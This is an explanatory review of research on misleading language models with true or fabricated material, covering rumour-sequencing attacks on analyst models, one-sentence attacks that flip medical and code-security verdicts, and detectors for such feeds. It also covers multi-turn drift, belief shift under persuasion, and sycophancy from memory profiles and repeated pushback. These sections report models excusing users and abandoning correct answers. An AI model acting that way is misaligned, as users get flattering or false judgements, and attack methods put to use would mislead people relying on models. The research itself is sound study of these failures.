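Two kinds of review failed to stop most of the rumours. In the first, a rumour passed if at least three of the five analysts accepted it, and 59.6% to 75.0% passed, depending on the group of models. In the second, a judge model read the feed and all five analysts' reports, and accepted 57.7% to 69.5% of the rumours.

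Voting corrects errors only if the voters are usually right and make different mistakes. If each analyst had an independent 70% chance of accepting each target, a majority of the five would accept 84% of them, so voting would make matters worse. The actual majority-vote rates were close to those of single analysts, which suggests that the five runs mostly agreed on each target. This is unsurprising because all five had read the same feed.

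The judge was DeepSeek-R1-14B, which had itself accepted 76.8% of targets when it served as an analyst, so its failure is weak evidence of how a stronger judge would do.

### The step the model supplies

One target claim was that Ahmed Merabet, the police officer in the Charlie Hebdo case mentioned earlier, was the first person killed in the attack. The feed's seven posts reported that the attack had begun, that Merabet was on duty outside and confronted the attackers, that people were sharing the hashtag #JeSuisAhmed, and that he had died. All five analysts and the judge accepted the claim. One analyst's stated reason was that the timeline suggested an early encounter.

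The claim follows from the posts only if the reader also assumes that Merabet died in the first confrontation and that the attackers had killed nobody before it. No post states either assumption, and the second is false. *Lying with Truths* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the conference paper that introduced the sequencing attack, points out that the gunmen had already killed the journalists inside the building.

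Bayes' rule shows how weak the evidence was. Twelve people died, so a reader who knows nothing else should give Merabet a 1 in 12 chance of having been the first, or odds of 1:11. The posts make the claim more likely than not only if they are more than 11 times as probable when he was the first victim as when he wasn't. But an officer's presence, confrontation and death would have produced much the same posts in either case. Even if the posts were three times as probable when he was the first victim, which is a generous estimate, the probability that he was would be only 21%.

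The missing premise can concern something other than time. In the Sydney example, a count of 13 people appeared alongside reports of hostages, and the model concluded that there were 13 hostages. In the Ferguson example, police released footage and media coverage shifted to the dead man's character. The model took these events as signs of a coordinated smear campaign. The attack did not always work. In the Putin example, only two of the five analysts accepted the claim that journalists had orders to stay in Moscow for a major announcement, so it failed the vote.

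### How much of the effect comes from order?

Hu and colleagues tested simpler versions of the attack on the Charlie Hebdo event:

| Version of the attack | Acceptance rate | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Full procedure | 77.0% | |
| Without splitting and sequencing | 69.7% | −7.3 points |
| Without feedback from the reviewer | 63.5% | −13.5 points |
| One model with a single prompt | 26.8% | −50.2 points |

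The 50-point gap between the full procedure and the single prompt is not an order effect. The single prompt also asked for selected material in a series of posts, but the model had to do everything at once, without revising. The two versions also differ in their prompts and in how much computation they use.

The second row comes closest to measuring the effect of order, but removing the sequencing role also leaves the draft as a single piece instead of separate posts and takes away a round of revision. The 7.3 points therefore combine the effects of order, splitting and revision. The effect of order alone could be larger than 7.3 points, because splitting a smooth narrative into fragments could have made it less convincing and offset part of that effect.

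The difference could also be chance. The rates for the Charlie Hebdo event are consistent with about 35 distinct targets, so 7.3 points is equivalent to the result changing in all five runs for two or three targets. The comparison also seems to use only one analyst model, since the full procedure's figures are identical to those for DeepSeek-R1-14B.

The study found that an elaborate arrangement of true material is persuasive. It did not test the finished posts in shuffled order, so it does not show whether shuffling them would make much difference.

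The length of the feed may matter too. GPT-4.1-mini accepted more targets when a feed had 11 to 15 posts than when it was shorter or longer. But feeds of different lengths also had different content, so length may not be the cause.

### Influential posts and valid evidence

The researchers next looked for the posts that most raised the probability of the target claim. They used 223 attack feeds covering 37 targets, and six open-weight models whose token probabilities they could read. They measured each post's "belief pull", the change in the log-odds of the target when the model reads that post alone instead of nothing. If the probability is 20% without the post and 50% with it, the pull is 1.39 nats.

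They then deleted the post with the strongest pull from the full feed and compared the result with deleting a random other post. Deleting the strongest post lowered the log-odds of the target by an average of 2.73 nats more, a further 15-fold reduction in the odds. The difference ranged from 0.08 nats for the smallest DeepSeek model to 7.71 for Qwen2.5-14B.

Deleting the strongest post turned acceptance into rejection in 15.5% of feeds, compared with 4.8% for deleting a random post. The models had initially accepted the target claim in about 60% of feeds, so deleting the strongest post reversed roughly a quarter of those acceptances. Most of the accepted claims did not depend on any single post.

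In a transplant test, Hu and colleagues inserted the strongest posts into 349 feeds of ordinary reporting about the same event. The log-odds rose by an average of 0.08 nats, indistinguishable from zero, and fell in some models. The researchers conclude that a post's influence depends on the narrative around it. But the test is weaker than it sounds, because the ordinary feeds covered 251 target claims and the posts came from attacks on only 37, so most of the posts must have gone into feeds about some other claim. There is no obvious reason why a post chosen to suggest that Merabet died first would affect belief in a different claim about the attack.

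The deletion test shows which posts matter, but not whether they matter because they are good evidence. To find out, the researchers built synthetic worlds, small networks of invented entities connected by relations such as "happened before" or "is inside". For example, one fragment might report that the gate opened before the alarm rang, and another that the alarm rang before the van left. Together they establish that the gate opened before the van left. They would not establish this if the second fragment reported only that a van left. Because every relation in these worlds is known, a program can check whether the fragments establish a claim.

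The researchers tested whether misleading feeds can be recognised by their dispersion, which measures how much belief pull varies among the posts in a feed. They scored dispersion by the probability that a random attack feed has a higher value than a random comparison feed, so 0.5 is no better than chance. On the Twitter data, dispersion scored 0.72, compared with 0.55 for the model's overall belief in the target.

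In the synthetic worlds, the signature disappeared when the comparison was fair:

| Attack narratives compared with | Score for dispersion |
|---|---|
| Short, plain fragments | 0.90 to 1.00 |
| Narratives written the same way from randomly chosen fragments | 0.42 to 0.55 |
| Narratives whose evidence establishes the claim | 0.28 to 0.51 |

Dispersion mainly reflected whether the material was written as a narrative. In two of the three models tested on supported claims, valid evidence produced more dispersion than the attacks did. A threshold that flagged 10% of the plain fragments would have flagged 81% to 100% of the valid narratives.

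A post's strong influence on a model is therefore not evidence that it is deceptive. An official notice that an airport has closed and a photograph of stranded passengers might both sharply raise the probability a model assigns to the closure, but only the notice establishes it. Telling such posts apart requires checking whether the claim follows from them, and a monitor built by the same team tries to do this.

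### Did the models believe something false?

Most of the target claims were not known to be false. Kochkina and colleagues' label counts for these six events include 402 false rumour conversations and 688 unverified ones, which add up to exactly 1,090. So the journalists could neither confirm nor refute 63% of the targets. For Ferguson, only 8 of 274 were labelled false. A model that accepts an unverified rumour on thin evidence has reasoned badly, but its belief may be true.

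The deletion test offers better evidence of false belief, because the source record refutes all 37 of its targets. Models accepted the target after reading 33% to 92% of those feeds, depending on the model. These rates are hard to generalise from, because the researchers chose feeds that had already fooled another model.

The wording of the final question is a second problem. The analysts had to say whether the feed supported the claim, and a feed can support a claim without making it probable. The posts about Merabet slightly raise the chance that he was the first victim, so "yes" is a defensible answer. *Lying with Truths* instead describes this step as asking whether the analyst believes the claim. The analysts' stated confidence doesn't show that they believed it, because they were rating their own summary of the feed and hadn't yet seen the claim.

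A model might also have known the rumour from its training and accepted it for that reason. A control experiment makes this unlikely as the main explanation. Without a feed, three models judged the 158 targets true in 6% to 20% of cases. With the feed, the figures were 57% to 89%:

| Model | No feed | Attack feed | Same feed, fictional names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.8% | 57.2% | 57.2% |
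| Qwen3-8B | 6.3% | 60.3% | 59.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.8% | 89.0% | 87.8% |

Replacing the real names with fictional ones hardly changed the results. This is the study's best evidence that the models accepted the false belief because of the text of the feed, and not because they already knew the people and places.

It is less certain that the "true" posts were all true. The attacking model wrote new posts based on the source material, and another instance of the same small model checked them. Much of the source material was labelled "non-rumour", which means it was not circulating as an unverified claim, whether or not anyone had confirmed it.

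The test also gave the attacker an unusual advantage, because the analyst saw only the attacker's posts. A real feed would include other people's reports, perhaps one that journalists had died before Merabet did. *Lying with Truths* acknowledges that the simulation leaves out such counter-narratives.

Finally, the panel contains none of the strongest models of 2026. Its newest commercial model, Claude Haiku 4.5, dates from October 2025 and had the lowest acceptance rate, at 42.4%. Current models may therefore be less vulnerable than the older ones tested, although another experiment suggests that the problem remains.

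### One true sentence

In *The One-Pixel of Reasoning*, Hu, Sun and colleagues (2026) added one sentence based on the original evidence and kept all of that evidence in the same order. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6, on 1,000 medical research questions and 1,000 pieces of code, half of which had a security flaw. An attacking model looked for an inference that the right answer depended on, and wrote sentences that made the inference seem less secure without stating a different answer.

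In one case, the added sentence correctly stated that a piece of code wrote data within the limits of its memory buffer. But the code had an unrelated flaw that would let an attacker inject HTML into a web page. The model changed its verdict from vulnerable to safe, with a confidence of 0.98.

This experiment isolates the faulty inference better than Generative Montage does. The source already contains the grounds for the added sentence, so the sentence adds no new evidence and should have a likelihood ratio of 1. The attacker hasn't hidden or moved anything. The model may be treating the sentence as a hint that buffer limits are what matters, much as the tenant takes the landlord's remark about paint as an answer about damp.

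The researchers use a simplified model, in which each inference adds a fixed amount to an answer's score, to explain how one sentence can be enough to change the answer. Suppose the right answer scores 3 and its rival 2.5, and one inference contributes 2 of the 3 points. Weakening that inference by more than a quarter removes over half a point, so the rival wins. The right answer is better protected when it has a large lead or when its support is spread over many inferences. The proof covers only this idealised scoring, but it explains why an attacker would look for an inference that is both important and easy to question.

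An attack counted as successful if any of up to ten sentences overturned a correct answer. The average success rate was 54.9% for commercial models and 80.0% for open-weight ones. Attacks still overturned 47.6% of the correct answers from GPT-5.6-terra, the most accurate model on the medical questions.

These figures overstate the effect of a single sentence, because ten tries give random changes more chances to be counted, just as comparing more orders raises the flip rate. Commercial models averaged about 19% on the medical questions with only the first sentence, compared with 57.8% over ten tries. When the attacker had to choose one sentence without testing it on the target model, the rate for GPT-5.6-terra was 26.8% on medicine and 20.5% on code. The open-weight models' results on code are especially hard to interpret, because these models were right about only 54.4% of the samples, barely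 better than guessing. Many of the correct answers they lost may therefore have been lucky guesses.

A controlled comparison gives more reliable evidence. With three tries per question, the share of answers overturned was 22.0 percentage points higher for sentences aimed at a decisive inference than for sentences aimed at a minor one, and 26.5 points higher than for neutral restatements of the source. Random changes should be about equally common in all three conditions, so they cannot explain these differences. The comparison used only GPT-5.6-luna, as both attacker and target.

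Some of the added sentences were not strictly true. In the successful attacks on GPT-5.6-luna, the same model acting as a checker found fabricated facts in 11.9% of the medical sentences and 4.2% of the code sentences. The checker could rarely identify which sentence the attacker had added.

### Search results and fabricated evidence

An attacker could also use a search tool to mislead a model with true statements, because the tool's ranking determines which documents the model reads and in what order. Known attacks on retrieval, such as PoisonedRAG, plant malicious documents among the sources. An attacker limited to genuine pages would have to rank some higher and others lower.

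The tests of document order described earlier suggest that reordering alone would have a limited effect on most models. Burying a page so deeply that the model never reads it is more serious, because it amounts to selecting what the model reads. The earlier tests did not combine selection with reordering, so they don't measure how much an attacker could mislead a model by both choosing and ordering genuine search results.

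Attacks that invent their evidence exploit a different weakness. In *The Facade of Truth*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 write false claims based on real news articles and then fabricate supporting evidence, such as expert statements and leaked reports. Other instances of the model criticised and rewrote the evidence until it no longer contained obvious errors. Seven models rated their belief in 4,800 such claims from 1 to 5.

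The fabricated evidence raised belief in the false claims by 93.0% on average. For the subtlest claims, GPT-5's average rating rose from 1.94 to 3.91, from disbelief to belief. Evidence from an earlier method, without this process of criticism and rewriting, instead lowered GPT-5's rating to 1.72.

A reader who trusts an invented expert statement can reason well and still reach a false conclusion. The mistake is trusting the source, and the reader could discover it by tracing the statement to its supposed author. In the Merabet case, every post could pass that check and the conclusion would still be mistaken. A system that only verifies its sources is therefore better protected against fabrication than against paltering.

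The two studies can't show which attack is more effective. Wan and colleagues measured movement along a five-point scale, while Hu and colleagues counted yes-or-no verdicts. The studies also used different claims and mostly different models. A fair comparison would use the same false claims and the same final question for both attacks.

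## Do models drift in long conversations when nobody is attacking them?

In an ordinary conversation, nobody arranges the material to mislead the model. The user mentions facts as they come to mind, and the model replies before it has all of them. The model may do a task worse because the information arrives over several turns. Separately, its views may shift as text builds up in its context. Worse performance on a task with a known answer is a fault, but a belief shift, meaning a change in the answer to the same question after the model takes in more context, may be a fault or an improvement.

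### The same instruction, one piece at a time

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) splits complete instructions into pieces called shards. One instruction was a school maths problem about Jay, who wants 60 snowballs. He can make 20 an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes. Eight melt each hour, so he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours. In the split version, the user first asks how long Jay will take to get ready, then gives the rate, the target and the melting in separate messages. If a model answers before the user mentions the melting, its answer will probably be three hours.

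They tested 15 models on 600 instructions covering six kinds of task, including programming, database queries and summaries. Each model received the original instruction in one message, the shards as a list in one message, or no more than one shard per turn. On most tasks, GPT-4o-mini played the user, choosing which shard to reveal next and rewording it to fit the conversation. They ran every combination ten times.

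With the shards listed in one message, models kept 95% of their original score, so the rewording did little harm. When the shards arrived over several turns, scores fell by 39% on average. On most tasks, the split conversations even gave models an advantage, because they could make several attempts and the conversation ended as soon as one was correct. Two turns were enough to cause the problem. When the researchers split 31 instructions into two to eight shards, the number of shards made little difference to the reliability of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini.

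Translation was an exception, as neither of these two models did worse when a document arrived two sentences at a time. Each new piece only adds to a translation, whereas the detail about melting changes the whole answer about the snowballs.

### Less able or less reliable?

Laban and Hayashi describe the loss with two measures taken from the ten runs. Aptitude is the 90th-percentile score, which is close to the best run, and unreliability is the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. In the split conversations, aptitude was 16% lower and unreliability 112% higher, with an average gap of about 50 points between good and bad runs of the same instruction. They conclude that the models can still do the tasks, but much less reliably.

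The two measures make this contrast look sharper than it is. Four of the six tasks are pass-or-fail. On these, two successes in ten runs are enough for an aptitude of 100, and two failures are enough to bring the 10th percentile down to 0. A model's success rate on such a task could therefore fall from 80% to 20% without changing its aptitude or unreliability.

Turning off the models' randomness reduced unreliability much less in conversation than in a single message. When GPT-4o received the complete instruction at once, its unreliability fell from 17.8 points to 2.8. When the instruction was split across a conversation, about 30 points remained, even with the simulated user's randomness also turned off. Models don't always give the same reply at this setting, and a small difference in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

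Answering too soon may be part of the cause. On the programming and maths tasks, the average score was 31 when the model first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64 when it waited until the last fifth. This is a correlation, and models may wait on the problems where they can most easily tell that something is missing. But correct programs were also 27% longer in split conversations than when the model had the whole instruction at the start, which suggests that they contained code left over from earlier attempts.

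### Newer models still lose ground

In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on the same benchmark with five models. On a scale from 0 to 1, splitting the instruction lowered scores by 0.137 for GPT-5.6 Luna, 0.164 for Grok 4.5, 0.193 for GPT-4o, 0.211 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 0.224 for Qwen3-14B. Grok 4.5 scored highest with complete instructions, but GPT-5.6 Luna had the smallest drop.

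These figures can't be compared directly with the 39%, because the 39% is a relative drop and the two studies used different procedures, so they don't show that models have nearly solved the problem. GPT-4o, which was tested in both studies, lost an average of 0.284 over the six tasks in the 2025 study and 0.193 in the 2026 one, so much of the apparent progress comes from the change of procedure. Within the 2026 study, GPT-5.6 Luna lost about 30% less than GPT-4o, which suggests real but modest progress.

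Users also change what they want during a conversation. *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026) tested six models on 542 programming tasks, adding requirements over eight turns. Depending on the model, 40% to 73% of tasks lost behaviour that had been correct earlier, and later turns rarely restored it. Because the tasks grew, the result doesn't show how much of the loss came from spreading the requirements over turns.

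### Do a model's own replies cause the loss?

If a model guesses that Jay needs three hours to make his snowballs, that guess is still in its context when the user later mentions that some of them melt. To test whether earlier replies affect the last one, Li and colleagues replayed finished conversations with the user's messages unchanged. They replaced every earlier model reply with "Acknowledged" and had the model write its last reply again.

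Removing the earlier replies raised the average score across 2,973 conversations from 0.550 to 0.577. This recovered only about a seventh of the loss, which averages 0.186 across the five results listed above. The small average gain combines large gains and losses. Scores rose by 0.223 on tasks that involved calling software tools and fell by 0.133 on programming, where the earlier replies may have contained useful drafts. On pass-or-fail tasks, the edit turned 303 of 595 failures into passes and 195 of 1,329 passes into failures.

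Some of those results would have changed on any rerun, so Li and colleagues regenerated the last reply in 40 of Qwen3-14B's conversations, with and without the edit. The edited versions scored 0.358 higher on average, so chance variation doesn't explain the gain. But the researchers chose the 40 from conversations that had gone wrong, which left more room for improvement than usual. Length doesn't explain the gain either, because in 264 conversations, repeating "Acknowledged" until it was as long as the original reply helped almost exactly as much as writing it once.

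They also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone wrong. At least one replacement improved the result in 64% of them, though that figure is raised by having about six tries per conversation. Averaged by conversation, 32% of replacements helped, 11% hurt and 58% made no difference. The effect of replacing a reply barely correlated with how far the reply was from the user's last message, so the influence of a model's own words in these conversations isn't a simple recency effect.

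In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) studied real chats instead of simulated ones. Four models answered users' messages with either the full history or reduced versions of it. Replacing each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary often improved the answer, according to a GPT-5 judge, and 36% of the messages made sense without any history.

A user asked a model for code using UMAP, a data-plotting method, and later asked for another method, t-SNE, instead. The model carried over a setting from the UMAP code, which introduced a bug. A judge model flagged this kind of "context pollution" in 14% of GPT-5.2's replies and 39% of its conversations. The researchers retested the 96 cases in the three most common categories, replacing the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length, and all 96 problems disappeared.

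This shows that length alone didn't cause those problems. The result is otherwise less informative than it looks, because a model can't carry over a mistake from a reply that is no longer in the conversation. Rerunning the same 96 cases with the original replies would show how many of the problems were chance errors that would have disappeared anyway.

### When follow-up questions are simply harder

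Medical conversations provide evidence against the idea that a model's own replies cause it to drift. *ThReadMed-QA* (Munnangi and Savage, 2026) gave five models the questions from 238 Reddit exchanges between patients and medical professionals. GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 out of 100 on the first question to 59.0 on the third, and Claude Haiku 4.5's fell from 72.3 to 47.3.

The researchers then replaced the model's earlier replies with the physicians' real ones. If poor replies had caused the decline, scores should have recovered. Instead, GPT-5's score on the third question fell further, to 50.0, and GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B also did worse. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 clearly improved, by 3.6 points.

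Munnangi and Savage conclude that follow-up questions are mostly just harder. This is plausible, but they inferred the difficulty from what was left over after the replacement rather than measuring it directly. The physicians' replies may also have failed to help because they were short, averaging 62 words compared with 386 for GPT-5's. A model that imitated their brevity could have left out points that the scoring required.

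The study also found that a wrong answer was 1.9 to 6.1 times as likely after another wrong answer as after a correct one. That could mean that one error leads to another, or only that some patients have harder cases than others. A decline over a conversation therefore does not by itself show that the conversation caused it. Testing that requires also giving the model the same task in a single message, as Laban and Hayashi did.

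### Searching while the question is incomplete

Some systems look up documents before each reply, so an incomplete question also affects what they find. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, Handa and Azad (2026) studied questions that require several facts, such as where a film's director was born. They turned 750 of them into conversations and tested ten models with seven retrieval methods and without retrieval.

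They scored answers by how many words they shared with the correct answer. With retrieval, splitting the question lowered this score by 5.1 points, or 11.7%, and raised unreliability by 47%. As in the original study, a version with all the pieces in one message separates the effect of rewording from the effect of spreading the question over turns:

| Retrieval method | Lost through rewording | Lost through spreading over turns | Total loss |
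|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 (matches keywords) | 11.7 | −5.2 | 6.5 |
| Dense (matches meaning) | 7.2 | −1.2 | 6.0 |
| HippoRAG (extracts names from the query first) | 1.4 | 3.4 | 4.8 |
| Average of all seven methods | 5.8 | −0.6 | 5.1 |
| No retrieval | 2.5 | 1.5 | 4.0 |

On average, the rewording accounts for the entire loss. Keyword search lost the most from it, then regained some of that loss because every turn triggered a new search. HippoRAG was less sensitive to the wording but lost more when the question was split across turns.

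These figures make the conversation itself look almost harmless, partly because the researchers counted the best answer the model gave at any turn. The loss was much larger in another comparison, where the split conversation scored 11.6 points lower even when the system retrieved every supporting document in both versions. The model had the evidence but combined it less successfully when it arrived over several turns. The loss also varied widely between models. Gemma-4-31B lost only 0.7 points overall, compared with 5.4 for GPT-5.6 Luna.

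### Ask, expose, ask again

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, studied changes in models' views rather than their performance. They asked a model a question, gave it an activity that filled its context, and asked the question again. They defined belief shift as the share of answers that changed.

In two of the activities, another model argued with the one being tested. In the debate, both models could use any argument. In the persuasion task, one model used a fixed technique, such as supplying facts, for ten rounds. The questions for both activities were moral dilemmas and requests that raised safety concerns. The other two activities involved no argument. The model either read up to 80,000 words by or about a political figure or researched the subject online. The questions for these came from a political survey covering topics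 such as gun control.

The table shows the percentage of stated answers that changed, then the percentage of choices that changed when the model had to act. The persuasion figures are for the technique of supplying facts.

| | Debate | Persuasion | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 / 40.6 | 72.7 / 43.3 | 13.5 / 10.1 | 1.7 / 9.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 / 40.0 | 27.2 / 37.8 | 18.4 / 17.8 | 10.6 / 14.9 |
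| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 / 23.9 | 37.8 / 25.0 | 12.2 / 9.1 | 10.1 / 8.1 |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2 / 23.3 | 10.8 / 24.7 |

Each question had two possible answers, so a model that picked its second answer at random would change its answer 50% of the time. GPT-5 changed its answer about that often after a debate, so its first answer barely helped predict its second. After persuasion, it changed its answer more than half the time.

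These rates would probably be lower for ordinary questions. One model had accepted each safety request and the other had refused it, so the models already disagreed. A shift can also be towards caution. Geng and colleagues note that Claude Sonnet 4 often refused these requests and tended to persuade the other model that they might be harmful.

About a third of the answers that GPT-5 changed after reading a text moved away from the text's position. Conservative texts moved its answers a net 7.2 percentage points towards conservative ones, and progressive texts moved them a net 1.4 points towards progressive ones. There were equal numbers of each kind of text, so the average net movement was 4.3 points towards the text's side. Since 13.5% of answers changed in total, about 8.9% must have moved towards the text's side and 4.6% away from it. Some of the changes away from the text's side may just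 be the variation that any rerun produces.

### Stated views, actions and the amount of context

The second number in each table cell comes from tasks where the model had to choose an action or a software tool. Each choice implied a position, and GPT-5-mini judged which one. For example, choosing a vegan restaurant implied support for veganism.

Models' stated views and choices often shifted by different amounts. GPT-5's stated views changed far more than its choices under persuasion, while Claude Sonnet 4's choices changed more. After online research, 1.7% of GPT-5's stated answers changed, compared with 9.9% of its choices. A developer who tests only stated views could miss a change in how an assistant acts. Part of the difference may come from the measurement, because a model can choose a tool for practical reasons unrelated to its view.

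When persuasion lasted two to ten rounds, most of the change in stated views appeared early, while the choices kept shifting as the conversation went on.

The effect of reading more depended on the text. Geng and colleagues gave four models 5,000, 20,000 or 80,000 tokens of two conservative and two progressive works. More text generally produced a larger shift with the conservative works, but with the progressive ones any shift usually came early and further reading added little. Most of the models already leaned progressive, so they had more room to move in the conservative direction. GPT-5, for example, gave the conservative answer to only 22% of the survey questions before reading.

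To find out what causes the shift, the researchers masked up to 200 of the sentences most relevant to each question. This had no consistent effect, and they conclude that a text's general framing matters more than specific information. The evidence for that is thin, because an 80,000-word text has about 4,000 sentences at 20 words each, and the other 95% could easily contain the same arguments. A little specific information can also evidently be enough to change answers, since 77% of Grok 4's answers changed when it received only the ten most relevant sentences from a selection of conservative texts.

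### What the model remembers about its user

Many chatbots now keep a memory profile, a summary of the user drawn from earlier chats. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested how such profiles affect personal advice. Thirty-eight US students used a chatbot for two weeks and sent it an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then gave five models ten accounts of personal conflicts, each ending with some version of "Was I wrong?" The accounts came from a Reddit forum whose members had decided that the writer was in the wrong. The researchers counted a reply as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the writer was at fault in any way.

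| | Sycophantic replies without context | Change with the student's chats | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | not significant |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |

Adding a memory profile raised the share of replies in which Gemini 2.5 Pro excused the writer from under a third to roughly three-quarters. The profile, unlike the chats, came with an instruction to personalise the reply, and Jain and colleagues suggest that this instruction may matter more than the information about the user. The amount of text can't explain the increase, because a profile is much shorter than the chats it summarises.

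Some models became more agreeable even when the added text had nothing to do with the user. The researchers filled the context with artificial conversations about factual topics and writing tasks, and sycophantic replies increased by 5 points for GPT-4.1 mini, 9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 15 for Llama 4 Scout. The Llama figure is the least certain because the model produced nonsense with more than half of these contexts, which the researchers excluded.

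The students also rated how closely the model's explanations of political issues matched their own views. Having a student's chats in context did not by itself change the ratings significantly. The match improved only to the extent that the model could infer the student's politics from the chats.

### Has the model made a mistake or learned something?

A model that reads about three failed trials of a policy should become less confident that the policy works. A shift in its beliefs is an error only if the new context justifies no shift, a smaller one, or one in the opposite direction.

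Questions with known answers make it easiest to tell whether a model has made a mistake. Jay needs five hours however the facts arrive, so a model that answers three after the last message is wrong. The survey and the moral dilemmas have no answer key to show whether GPT-5's second answer was better than its first. GPT-5 may have changed its answer because a new argument gave it good reason to, or because of ten rounds of insistence. The experiment can't separate these two explanations, and the effect of deliberate pushback needs separate tests.

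Researchers can also add context that is irrelevant to the question. The artificial conversations in Jain and colleagues' study contained no evidence about who was to blame in a quarrel, so the increase in sycophantic replies must be an error. The students' own chats are almost as clear a case, because they might contain a few hints about someone's character but hardly enough to overturn a judgement about a particular incident.

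A model's own replies give it no new evidence, though they can contain useful work, such as a draft program or an intermediate calculation. A guess doesn't become more probable because the model has written it down, so its presence in the conversation should have a likelihood ratio of 1. Replaying a conversation with the replies removed, as Li and colleagues did, can therefore reveal an error even without an answer key, provided the replies contained no useful work and unedited reruns don't show the same change.

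All these methods can show that a shift was wrong, but not how far a model should have moved when the new text does contain evidence. To calculate that, researchers need a task with exact probabilities, such as Filbry and colleagues' protein game, because political texts don't have known likelihood ratios.

### Keeping the content and changing the order

None of these studies tested whether a model reaches a different conclusion when the same material arrives over several turns in a different order. The closest is Laban and Hayashi's analysis of their summary task, in which the user supplied new documents at every turn and the model cited them in an updated summary. In summaries written at the eighth turn, 20% of the citations were to documents from that turn, compared with 8% for the second and third turns. Models also favoured documents from the first turn, much as they favour the beginning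 of a single long prompt. Position therefore affected which documents the models cited, but the analysis doesn't show whether it would change the models' conclusions.

The researchers also shuffled their shards, but only within a single message as a quality check. They rejected any instruction whose average score when shuffled was below 80% of its original score, which removed the instructions most sensitive to order. In the conversations for the four pass-or-fail tasks, the simulated user chose the order of the shards in response to the model's replies. Handa and Azad used a fixed order because their later pieces referred back to earlier ones.

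The other experiments changed the replies, the amount of context or its content. Feng and colleagues' diagnostic test did reorder findings that arrived one at a time, but the models often stopped before they had received the same evidence in each order.

Geng and colleagues' materials could be used to test order effects directly. A model would read a conservative and a progressive text before answering the survey, with the order reversed in a separate run. Suppose it gives 22% conservative answers before reading, 30% when the conservative text comes last and 24% when it comes first. The average after reading is 27%, so the content raised the share of conservative answers by 5 points, and the order made a difference of 6 points.

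If the model also wrote a comment after each text, the researchers could repeat the test with those comments replaced by "Acknowledged". If the 6-point difference disappeared, the model's comments would be the likely cause, but if it remained, the cause would have to be the order of the texts.

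## How does repeated pushback wear down a correct answer?

In these conversations, the user repeatedly rejects a correct answer, whereas most users in the earlier ones supplied information or asked for help. Collapse is the point at which the model drops the correct position and asserts the user's false one.

### When a model should give way

Some objections are good evidence that an answer is wrong. Suppose a model answers 80% of a certain kind of question correctly, so the odds that an answer is right are 4:1. Its user objects to 90% of its wrong answers but also to 30% of its right ones. An objection is then three times as likely when the answer is wrong, so it lowers the odds to 4:3, or a 57% chance that the answer is right. If the user knew the subject better and objected to only 10% of the right answers, the odds would fall to 4:9, and the model should treat its answer as probably wrong.

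If a model treated three objections from the first user as coming from three independent people, it would lower its estimated odds of being right from 4:1 to 4:27, a 13% chance. That would be a mistake, because someone who objected once will probably object again whether or not the answer is right.

*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) similarly distinguishes pressure messages, which disagree without adding information, from evidence messages, which add some. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) judge a change of answer by the support available at the time, not by whether the new answer is correct. By this standard, a model that adopts a wrong answer from a reliable source has reasoned well.

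A model can also err by keeping its old answer when the text in front of it warrants a new one, which He, Xu and colleagues (2026) call stubbornness in *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence*. A test that only measures how often a model yields can't distinguish a discerning model from a stubborn one. When Shapira and colleagues had a user suggest a different answer, Claude Opus 5 adopted it 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. When the suggestion came from a source described as trustworthy, the rates rose to 27% and 98%. Half of the suggestions were correct, so Opus 5 must have turned down many that would have improved its answers.

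### From one challenge to seven

The simplest test is to ask a model "Are you sure?" once. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, summarises the FlipFlop experiment of 2023, in which this question lowered models' accuracy by 5% to 25%. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), the same question changed 4% to 11% of answers, while an explicit false objection changed 15% to 34%.

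Pushback without new information rarely corrects wrong answers. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) found that pushback corrected only about 13% of them. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, separated the objection from the alternative answer that often comes with it. Qwen2.5-7B made 81 errors that remained after one request to answer again. Further requests corrected two of them and starting a new chat corrected none, but stating the right answer corrected 75% to 95%. A user who doesn't know the answer therefore can't learn much by objecting and seeing whether the model keeps its answer.

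A model can also withdraw its answer without adopting another. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) counts these cases separately, because combining them with switches to a wrong answer can change which of two conditions looks worse.

In 2025, researchers began to test longer conversations. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (Hong, Byun and colleagues, 2025) introduced SYCON-Bench, a set of 500 five-turn conversations. It measures how many turns a model keeps its position and, in debates, how often it switches sides. In the debates, the user repeats the same sentence of disagreement four times without giving a reason. On average, Qwen2.5-7B kept its position for 0.83 turns and switched sides 2.63 times, while the 72-billion-parameter version kept its position for 4.90 turns and almost never switched.

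Models were less able to hold out when the user's question contained a false presupposition and the follow-up messages defended it. None lasted more than 3.21 turns on average. When Hong and colleagues asked models directly about presuppositions they had initially failed to correct, the models identified 51% to 75% of them as false. The failures on the rest may have come from a lack of knowledge.

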